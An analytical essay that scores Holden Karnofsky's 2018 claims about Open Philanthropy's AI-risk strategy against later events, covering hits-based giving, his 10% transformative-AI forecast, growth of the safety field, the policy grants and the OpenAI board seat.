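# Karnofsky's 2018 account of Open Philanthropy's AI-risk strategy, scored against what followed

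## What Karnofsky claimed in 2018 and how to score it

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking foundation that advised Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on how to give away most of their fortune. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007 after leaving a hedge fund. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In early 2018, when Karnofsky was its Executive Director, it had about 20 staff and gave between $100 million and $200 million a year to causes including criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemics and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

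*The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is a long interview with Karnofsky, published on 27 February 2018 as episode 21 of the podcast by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Karnofsky explained how Open Philanthropy chose its causes, why it took large risks, and what it hoped to achieve in AI. He gave a probability, a method and some standards of success, years before anyone could know the results.

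Karnofsky had a reason to make the work sound promising, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had a reason not to press him too hard, which affects how much weight to put on Karnofsky's tone. Wiblin told listeners that they had recorded the episode then because Open Philanthropy was hiring, including for three specialist posts on AI risk, and Karnofsky ended his pitch by urging everyone to apply. Wiblin also disclosed that Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, but said he did not think this had changed the interview. Karnofsky himself described the hazard when he said that a philanthropist never again tells a bad joke, because everyone who might want money laughs. None of this makes his claims false, and at several points he was candid about weaknesses in the foundation's work.

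### The claims

Karnofsky's case for spending on AI started from what the foundation called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He saw two main ways for this to go badly. A powerful system might pursue a badly specified goal, which he called accident risk, or a state might use such systems for harm, which he called misuse risk. Five of his claims are specific enough to check.

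- There was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.
- Field-building was the right core intervention. The foundation would pay for the people, posts and institutions that turn a subject into a career, so that hundreds or thousands of experts would already have thought about the dangers when the technology arrived.
- Too few people worked on the gravest policy questions. Analysts were already studying AI and unemployment. Karnofsky wanted people to work out what happens if AI gives one country a sudden technological lead, and what agreements governments could reach beforehand.
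- The labs at the cutting edge, such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, set the tone on safety for other AI researchers and for everyone else.
- OpenAI was heading in a good direction. Open Philanthropy had given it $30 million and held a seat on its board. Karnofsky called its leaders genuinely committed to safety, reported "plenty of disagreements" about what that meant, and was optimistic about where they would end up.

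Anyone can count safety researchers or read OpenAI's corporate documents. But the field-building claim and the value of the OpenAI grant both depend on what would have happened if the foundation had spent its money on something else, which we can't observe.

Karnofsky also told Wiblin that philanthropy needs somewhere between five and twenty years to show its impact. The foundation had then been giving at scale for only a couple of years. Counted from the interview, that range runs from 2023 to 2038, so in late 2026 it is fair to look for early successes but too early to conclude that there will be none. For AI, he offered an interim sign of progress, which he called "an intermediate thing": more people doing safety research than before, especially with the foundation's money. This is a weak test because the foundation already met it in 2018, as he pointed out, and because the number of researchers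 is an input to safety rather than a measure of safety itself.

### Hits-based giving

The whole programme was based on what the foundation called hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the expectation that a few very large successes will justify them all. Karnofsky compared it to venture capital. If each grant has a 90% chance of failing and a 10% chance of being a huge hit, ten grants might produce nine failures and one success big enough to justify all ten. He had described it the same way at an Open Philanthropy research event in New York in May 2017.

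The reasoning relies on expected value, the average result weighted by probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the foundation's current account of the approach, compares two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The foundation would regard them as equally promising, because the expected value of each is 500 deaths prevented.

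Karnofsky based his confidence that hits exist on history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid a team of agricultural scientists, including Norman Borlaug, to breed better crops for poor countries. The work began in Mexico and spread. India went from importing wheat to exporting it, and by some estimates this Green Revolution prevented a billion deaths from starvation. The contraceptive pill cost far less to start. The activist Margaret Sanger knew of Gregory Pincus, a scientist studying fertility in rabbits, and persuaded the philanthropist Katharine McCormick to fund him. The decisive research cheque was for $40,000. Karnofsky argued that a government of the time would have been unlikely to fund either project.

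These stories show that a hit can be enormous, but they can't show how often hits occur. Karnofsky had looked for patterns in a casebook of a hundred philanthropic successes, which he granted were cherry-picked, and a success rate can't be calculated without counting the failures. His 10% is therefore an illustration, not a measured rate. Credit is also harder to assign than the stories suggest. In 2024, the foundation itself described the Green Revolution in *Seven philanthropic wins* as work that Rockefeller's grantees developed together with governments, private companies and the Ford Foundation.

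Even if the 10% is right, a funder who follows the method perfectly has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting no hits from ten grants, assuming grants succeed or fail independently. The chance of exactly one hit is about 39%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. The funder would need 29 grants for the chance of at least one hit to pass 95%.

A single grant's result is even weaker evidence of a funder's skill. If a skilled funder's grants hit 10% of the time and a poor funder's hit 2% of the time, their failure rates are 90% and 98%, so one failure barely helps distinguish the two. A hit is better evidence, but a poor funder who makes ten grants still has about an 18% chance of at least one hit.

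Grants on AI risk also don't fit the assumption of independence well, because many of them can be hits only if transformative AI arrives. Suppose that has a 50% chance of happening, and that each grant would then have a 20% chance of being a hit. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that all ten fail rises from 35% to 55%.

For these reasons, a decision and its outcome need separate verdicts. The verdict on a decision depends on what the funder knew at the time, what else the money could have done, and whether the odds were reasonable. The verdict on an outcome depends on what happened and how much of it the grant caused. Either verdict can be good when the other is bad. Open Philanthropy left some evidence about its decisions, because staff who proposed a grant had to write down numerical predictions, their reservations and the best case against it. But a funder who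 expects nine grants in ten to fail can abuse the distinction to excuse any particular failure. Only a long record can test that excuse. A funder with a true 10% hit rate would have thirty failures in a row only about 4% of the time.

In the simple model so far, a failed grant loses only the money spent on it. This is the model's weakest part, as some invented figures show. If a hit scores +100 and an ordinary failure scores 0, a grant with a 10% chance of a hit is worth 10 on average. Adding a 2% chance that the grant does serious damage, scored at −600, lowers the average to 10 − 12 = −2. The programme then does net harm even though hits outnumber disasters five to one, because each disaster cancels out six hits. The funder would probably not notice, because a set of ten such grants has about an 82% chance of containing no disaster.

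Venture capital is a poor guide here because an investor can lose no more than the stake, whereas a grant that speeds up a dangerous technology can do other people harm far greater than the size of the grant. Karnofsky did consider that funding could backfire. He told Wiblin about research by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser on fields, including nanotechnology, that early backers had apparently stunted by letting hype run ahead of the science until scientists avoided the subject. The foundation also had a rough filter for the grants that program officers could make at their discretion, which accounted for about a tenth of their budgets. These grants went through within 24 hours by default, but a major red flag or a downside risk could stop them.

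The foundation, now Coefficient Giving, has since put more emphasis on possible harm. It says that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome, and it looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable. It suspects that its models are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases. It also describes a less pessimistic spread of results than Karnofsky's nine failures in ten, in which some grants achieve nothing, many do about as well as expected, and a few account for a disproportionate share of the good.

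It also lists three hits: David Baker's protein-design laboratory, the movement to loosen American zoning rules, and campaigns that won cage-free pledges from more than 2,700 companies. It first funded the laboratory in 2017, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2018, Karnofsky had already cited the cage-free campaigns as an early hit. The disappointments include work on gene drives against malaria, which he had described to Wiblin as a way to eradicate the disease sooner and which has not yet saved lives. Neither list includes a grant from the AI-risk programme.

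### Scoring the 10% forecast

On the podcast, Karnofsky repeated a forecast he had made two years earlier. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), he had said with moderate confidence that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, and with high confidence that it was at least 1%. He thought surveys of AI researchers were not very informative, because people answered more or less off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei (later chief executive of Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were drawing up a list of core unsolved problems in AI. The list did not look especially long, and no item on it clearly needed decades of trial and error.

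All three advisers were friends of his and early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. He also named findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems. He did not assign 10% to every speculative technology; he gave lab-grown meat a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. The forecast was reasonable to believe in 2016. The evidence was thin and came from a sympathetic circle, but it was enough to support such a modest claim.

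The claim's outcome is still open. The window closes in 2036 if counted from the essay, as Muehlhauser does in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, or in 2038 if counted from the interview. The claim is also hard to score because "at least 10%" is a floor. Someone who privately believed 60% could have said it truthfully, and no single outcome can refute it. Scoring it requires treating it as a forecast of exactly 10%, which disadvantages Karnofsky if transformative AI arrives and favors him if it does not.

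Forecasters commonly use two scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As defined here, lower is better for both scores.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
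|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If transformative AI fails to arrive by 2038, a sceptic who said 1% will score slightly better than Karnofsky. If it does arrive, someone who said 50% would score better than both, and Karnofsky will beat the sceptic by a modest margin on the Brier score and a wide one on the logarithmic score, where the penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty.

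By the same arithmetic, a forecast of 10% is better than one of 1% whenever the true chance is above 5.5% on the Brier score, or about 4% on the logarithmic score. A forecast of 50% is better than one of 10% when the true chance is above 30% on the Brier score, or about 27% on the logarithmic score. Anyone who now puts the chance of transformative AI by 2038 above 30% should expect Karnofsky's figure to turn out much better than the sceptic's but still too low. Even then, one forecast could not show that he was well calibrated. As he explained to Wiblin, calibration means that things a person calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and checking that takes many forecasts.

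Events can still change the estimate before the window closes. Karnofsky told Wiblin that an AI could count as transformative if it could read the scientific literature, propose experiments and greatly accelerate science. By December 2026, part of this had happened. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published by the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reported that Anthropic's model Claude had settled this decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, described AI solutions from OpenAI to what she called the two big open problems in optimization.

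AI research also shows signs of acceleration. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

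A great deal of work in mathematics and AI research, though, needs only a computer. The effects of AI are much less visible in the wider economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

How much that gap matters depends on the definition. One test in the 2016 essay is whether AI systems can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at a similar cost. This tests ability, so AI could pass even if adoption were slow. Another test requires AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some new technology, and people must eventually credit that technology with a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which nobody could confirm until well afterwards. That is also a very high standard. When Muehlhauser charted six measures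 of human welfare and empowerment across recorded history, the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the world wars.

Nothing has met that standard as of late 2026, and the effects may come years after AI has the necessary ability. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and suggests ten years as a naive estimate for AI. On that estimate, systems that reached the necessary ability in 2028 would transform the economy only around 2038, at the edge of Karnofsky's window. The forecast remains unresolved, but events so far have counted much more against the 1% view than the 10% one.

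### The search for a timelines researcher

Karnofsky was dissatisfied with his own estimate. "I don't think we've done a wonderful job on it," he told Wiblin, and he doubted that anyone else had either. Muehlhauser had briefly studied AI timelines for the foundation in 2016, and a few people elsewhere worked on the question, often in their spare time. Karnofsky wanted someone to make it their life's work and produce a probability distribution that others could examine.

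*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) came closest to what he had asked for. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made several guesses at how much computation training a transformative system would take, some based on the human brain and one on the whole of animal evolution. She then estimated how fast the supply of computation was growing, how fast algorithms were becoming more efficient, and when supply would meet the requirement. The draft did not represent the foundation's view. It grew out of discussions with Amodei and another adviser, Paul Christiano, so it was not a fully independent check on the 2016 estimate, though Cotra's conclusions were her own.

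She estimated a chance of about 15% by 2036 and even odds by about 2050. In 2022 she revised these to about 35% by 2036 and even odds by about 2040. Both of her 2036 estimates are above Karnofsky's floor for that year.

Scott Alexander, whose earlier blog Karnofsky had cited in 2018 as an example of calibrated prediction, reviewed the report's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Alexander judged that Cotra had been right about most of the hard parts, above all that progress would come from ever larger amounts of computation. But her forecast date was about twenty years later than current forecasts, mostly because of one input. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, a figure she drew mainly from one paper on image recognition. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later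 data from the research group Epoch AI put the gain at about 200% a year.

Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it both implied that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold each year, but the measured growth was 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. Davidson's extension had moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, the median date moved to 2030.

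The careful model had given less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast. Karnofsky's floor did not need such a correction, mainly because it was a much weaker claim. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside the foundation, now also regularly publishes forecasts of this kind, revising them as new evidence comes in. It built its original model around a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

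## Whether the grants built a research and policy field

Karnofsky thought philanthropy could produce experts on the dangers of AI because it had built academic fields before. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, he said that professors rarely switch into a neglected subject because they already have a specialty, and students stay away because it has no professors. Funders had overcome this problem in geriatrics by paying for every stage of a career at once.

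He wanted to do the same for research that makes a serious AI accident less likely, and he gave examples of what researchers might study. One was reward learning, which means teaching a system a goal that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. OpenAI and DeepMind had taught an AI to do a backflip this way, by having people judge its attempts. Another was adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a system, such as a picture that any person would call a dog but that an image classifier labels an ostrich with complete confidence. On the policy side, he worried that a country might suddenly gain a lead in AI, and he compared this to the start of the Cold War, when a couple of countries were ahead of everyone else in one branch of science.

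The plan had to avoid the kind of hype that, according to Muehlhauser's research, had stunted nanotechnology. Karnofsky recalled that hype had also hurt cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and he concluded that a funder should not set the press against scientists, because scientists decide who gets tenure. Wiblin added that an earlier guest had told him people can turn possible allies into opponents by announcing that their part of a field matters more than the rest.

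### How many people work on safety

The field was tiny when Open Philanthropy entered it. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar 2017) estimates that the field spent about $6.6 million in 2016. By Farquhar's count, the largest technical group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with seven research fellows at the end of that year. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers.

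Nobody has kept a consistent count since then, so the figures below come from several people who used different methods. The 2022 forum post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* collected most of the earlier figures.

| Date | Technical safety researchers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 | Benjamin Todd's estimate, from 2022 |
| September 2018 | 37, plus MIRI's staff | Hand count, mostly of people with at least a PhD; 38 more worked on safety part-time |
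| 2020 | About 50 | A Vox article |
| 2022 | 100 to 200 | Informal estimates on forums and Twitter |
| 2022 | About 300 | Estimated full-time staff at known organisations |
| 2025 | About 620 | Estimated full-time staff at known organisations |

The field appears to have doubled in three years, judging by the last two rows, which are the safest to compare. Growth since 2018 is roughly tenfold across the whole table. The 2025 figure is probably too low. It comes from a list of 68 active organisations, with staff numbers estimated largely from their websites. The list leaves out several Chinese institutes and people who work on safety at universities or companies without belonging to a safety group. It also counts 10 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, though a member of the centre put the number at about 18.

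A second measure is the share of published machine-learning papers that are about AI safety. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences. It classed 9 of 2,701 papers (0.3%) as AI safety in 2019, and 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026, before that year's third conference. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the border between safety and neighbouring subjects such as fairness or factual accuracy is blurred. But a share is more informative than a headcount here, because it accounts for the growth of AI research as a whole.

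Karnofsky had hoped for hundreds or thousands of people in the field. There are clearly hundreds, and probably thousands if everyone who writes a safety paper counts. The subject also escaped the fate of nanotechnology, at least in universities. His sample problems held up reasonably well. Adversarial robustness was the largest branch of safety research from 2020 to 2022, until interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, overtook it. Reward learning became a standard method for training chatbots. Companies would probably have paid for much of that work anyway, since it also improved their products.

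### Where the money went

The foundation's spending has grown even faster than the field. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 150 times what the entire field spent in 2016. These totals cover much more than research. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation, put its 2024 commitments to technical safety research projects at roughly $50 million in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025).

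Karnofsky had said he wanted "a major academic field", but the biggest recent grants were for organisations that are not university departments. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an independent laboratory that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

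This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal, because Open Philanthropy was already funding independent groups such as MIRI in 2018. There is also a practical case for it, since the foundation now encourages grantees to budget for large amounts of computing power and salaries that can compete for top talent, which are hard to provide inside a university. But independent groups can be fragile. MIRI gave up technical research in 2024 and turned to advocacy.

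The AI Fellows programme was the part of the 2018 plan closest to the geriatrics model, and it stayed small. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* describes a first class of seven machine-learning researchers, chosen from more than 180 applicants and supported through their PhDs for about $1.2 million over five years. Open Philanthropy chose eight fellows from more than 175 applicants in 2019 and eleven in 2022, the last class it lists. The five classes cost about $8.7 million in total, less than the $10 million the foundation approved in 2026 as a first grant for a single institute, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

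The programme also selected people for their existing interest in the long-term effects of AI. Some of them would presumably have worked on safety anyway, so the programme added fewer researchers than it had fellows. Mentorship programmes now train many more people. Berger wrote that MATS, a mentorship programme the foundation supports, trains more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year, and that a recent graduate had won a best-paper award at a leading AI conference.

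### How much of the growth the foundation caused

The timing suggests that Open Philanthropy was not the main cause of the boom. Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022, while the AI Fellows programme was running. They then jumped to 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chatbots gave researchers capable systems to experiment on and gave companies a commercial reason to hire people who could make models behave as intended. Google DeepMind staff are authors on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51.

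Acknowledgments and affiliations also suggest that most of the recent growth came from researchers outside the community that Open Philanthropy funded. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a visible link to a dedicated safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, about 150 of 954 did. The 2026 figure is a lower bound, because some links don't appear in a paper's text.

A supporter of the foundation could answer that growth without its money is a sign of success, since seed funding is meant to start a field that can eventually grow without it. Early grantees may also have written the papers and trained the mentors that later researchers relied on. The evidence gives this some support. Papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy 120 times, against 10 for the next philanthropic funder, and MATS has led more safety papers than any other organisation in the count. The foundation probably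 caused a large part of the growth of the field's specialised core, and a much smaller part of the field's spread into mainstream machine learning. Nobody can say how large that core would have become after ChatGPT without the early grants.

### The policy programme

On policy, the foundation followed Karnofsky's plan closely. It gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021 (Politico, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, October 2023). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later oversaw technology and national security policy at the White House and then became head of RAND, a large policy research organisation.

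In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser reviewed the early grants and acknowledged how little the foundation knew. Stricter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that a funder doesn't know whether reaching a goal would do good or harm.

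Karnofsky's example was a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect, which costs $25,000 per unit on average. If the 40% is instead a 25% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of 100 units of harm, each unit costs $100,000. The foundation therefore preferred research, training and institutions to campaigns for particular laws. It funded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) to study which goals were worth pursuing, and CSET to advise governments on matters such as technological competition between great powers.

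Muehlhauser suspected that some work had helped, including studies of semiconductor supply chains and AI seminars for congressional staff. But he presumed that each piece had improved the odds only very slightly, and he thought relatively few people in AI governance shared the foundation's focus on transformative AI. The shortage Karnofsky had described persisted nearly three years after his appeal.

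By 2025 about 500 people worked in AI safety policy and other non-technical AI safety roles, up from about 100 in 2022. This estimate is less reliable than the one for technical work, and in places too high. It includes all 25 people listed for a Cambridge research centre, although someone who works there thought only about a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of transformative AI.

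Fellowships were the most direct way to put such people into government, and they drew the most criticism. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology experts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported that by October 2023 Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for all three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer.

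Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would distract from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Several experts at Open Philanthropy's grantees favoured a licensing system for advanced AI, but Raji thought it would entrench companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to the foundation and its donors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

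Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies most and so help their smaller rivals.

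The stronger replies are that groups such as TechCongress also pay for congressional fellows, and that Washington badly lacked staff with technical knowledge, as both supporters and critics of the programme agreed. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also promised to value ideological diversity. Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on the fellows since the first grant. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, called the influence covert, which goes too far, because Horizon published its fellows' biographies. The complaint about disclosure still has force, since a reader of those biographies could easily miss who had paid for the programme.

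The dispute also shows that Muehlhauser's warning about hype applied to politics. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the focus on catastrophe was "speculative science fiction". Both he and Raji worked on the harms of existing AI, and these potential allies had become opponents in much the way Wiblin had described. Criticism from the right continued later, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revisited Horizon's funding alongside an argument over whether to restrict China's access to advanced chips. That subject was close to the one Karnofsky had wanted experts for.

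Access led to little legislation. Berger called progress on policy in 2024 disappointing. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to assess risks, the Senate's forums on AI produced no meaningful law that year, and an organised lobby formed against safety regulation. Berger had not predicted how strong the opposition would be, and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overreaching. California did pass a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. Berger and Oehlsen had named that bill in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* as an example of work they found valuable. This record weakens both the claim that the foundation had captured Washington and the claim that its policy grants had achieved their purpose.

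Karnofsky's own assessment was harsher. He had left the foundation for Anthropic by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Asked how well humanity was handling AI on a scale from 0 to 10, he answered "probably pretty close to a 0", because companies were racing to build it as fast as they could. His wife was Anthropic's president, so he had a large financial stake in one of those companies, which if anything makes his low score more credible.

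The score does not show whether field-building worked, since a foundation can train good researchers and the world can still ignore them. In the same interview, Karnofsky was much more positive about the research. He listed 39 useful projects people could work on and thought safety work now had clear goals and measurable results. But experts are only a means to a safer transition. The field-building half of the 2018 plan has gone well, while the half that depended on governments and companies acting on expert advice mostly has not.

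### The cost of learning first

In 2018 Karnofsky told Wiblin that the foundation's priority was to learn from its existing grants, and that it would be better to have a strong sense of its strategy before giving much more. This caution held back the foundation's AI work, at least in later years. Berger wrote in 2025 that spending on technical safety "was too slow" and that the foundation was "playing catchup". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff, disappointment with the results of earlier grants, and the foundation's slowness to notice that better AI had made safety research more productive.

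The slow start has a reasonable defence. Before large language models, researchers had few systems on which to test their ideas about dangerous AI, so more money might have funded more speculation. Favaloro, who was building a new technical grantmaking team at the foundation, agreed in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving. But he added that the team found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund when it looked for opportunities it had missed.

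This defence works better for research grants than for training. Field-building is supposed to fix a shortage of good projects, and training takes years. A student who began a five-year PhD in 2018 would have finished in 2023, as demand for safety researchers began to rise quickly. The first seven AI Fellows cost about $180,000 each, so doubling the class would have added roughly $1.2 million, around 1% of what the foundation gave away each year. The foundation had turned down more than 170 applicants. Some were surely unsuitable, but it is hard to believe that none of the next seven was worth the risk for a funder that expected most of its grants to fail.

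Coefficient Giving now makes a similar argument itself. It explains its rapid expansion partly by saying that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. That was also true in 2018. Waiting to make large research grants was defensible then. Training so few people was a mistake even given what the foundation knew at the time, and keeping research spending low after ChatGPT was a worse one. Berger and Oehlsen still describe a severe shortage of talent in the field, and Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them.

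## Whether the OpenAI grant and board seat were worth having

The foundation was much bolder in funding OpenAI than in its cautious support for students. In March 2017, it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Each annual payment of $10 million was more than the whole AI safety field spent in 2016. The full grant would have supported more than 160 PhD students at the cost per student of the first AI Fellows.

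OpenAI, founded in 2015, was then a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing AI research. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the grant would also put Karnofsky on the board, where he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research, intensive study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

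### Why the foundation wanted a seat

Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI was probably useful in itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art, and employing top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best.

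The foundation expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a leading lab would have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought that nobody could plan well for events ten or more years away, so a close relationship with such a lab would prepare it for more situations than any single line of research it could fund.

The two organisations had also started from different assumptions. OpenAI had at first stressed that AI should be widely distributed. The foundation thought this might reduce the danger, or increase it if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. OpenAI had since moved towards the foundation's view, but the foundation expected further disagreements, which it thought a partnership would make more productive.

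Open Philanthropy disclosed unusually close ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to the foundation. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing this, but the conflict of interest remained. The foundation had identified OpenAI as a leading lab largely on the views of its technical advisers, including these two. It also talked to other AI labs and to safety organisations before deciding.

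### The foundation's own test

The foundation wrote down in advance that it would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what the foundation thought, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading labs, and whether its leaders still agreed with the foundation about the main risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether the foundation's involvement was helping it become one.

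OpenAI remained a leading lab. It released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and its models are still among the strongest in late 2026. The foundation judged OpenAI's importance very well, since few organisations it could have funded in 2017 have mattered more.

It is much harder to show that the partnership changed OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI and DeepMind published their backflip experiment in June 2017. It was valuable safety research, but it appeared only three months after the grant, and Christiano, its lead author, was already at OpenAI. The researchers had probably done much of the work before Karnofsky attended a board meeting.

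The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 is a better candidate for something the board seat influenced. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. It also said it expected to publish less of its research for safety reasons. Karnofsky had then been a director for about a year. After Elon Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) listed only four directors, Karnofsky and three of the organisation's founders, so he could have had a great deal of influence. But OpenAI had begun to move away from its early emphasis on openness before the grant, as Open Philanthropy had noted, so it might have written much the same charter without him.

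When Wiblin asked whether he had made a useful contribution, Karnofsky declined to say, because a director is part of the organisation and he thought it would be inappropriate to separate his acts from OpenAI's. Open Philanthropy would ask only whether OpenAI was on track to do everything it could for safety. If it was, he told Wiblin and Harris, the foundation would be happy whether or not it could take any credit.

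This is a sensible test for whether to keep funding a good organisation. It can't show whether the seat was worth $30 million, because the foundation would pass even if OpenAI would have behaved just as well without Karnofsky.

The most direct account of what Karnofsky did comes from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant. Moskovitz wrote on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. This claim is modest, though Moskovitz had good reason to make a larger one. He added that he was unsure what he could legally share.

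OpenAI's later record on safety was mixed. In July 2023, it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because the amount would not grow with OpenAI's supply. If that supply quadrupled every year, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of it by 2027. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

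In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its work from within. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This is an improvement, but it came five years after Karnofsky left the board and a month after Anthropic announced a similar arrangement with METR. Competition between the two companies explains it better than a grant from 2017. The foundation's circle may deserve some credit for helping to create the assessors, since METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded.

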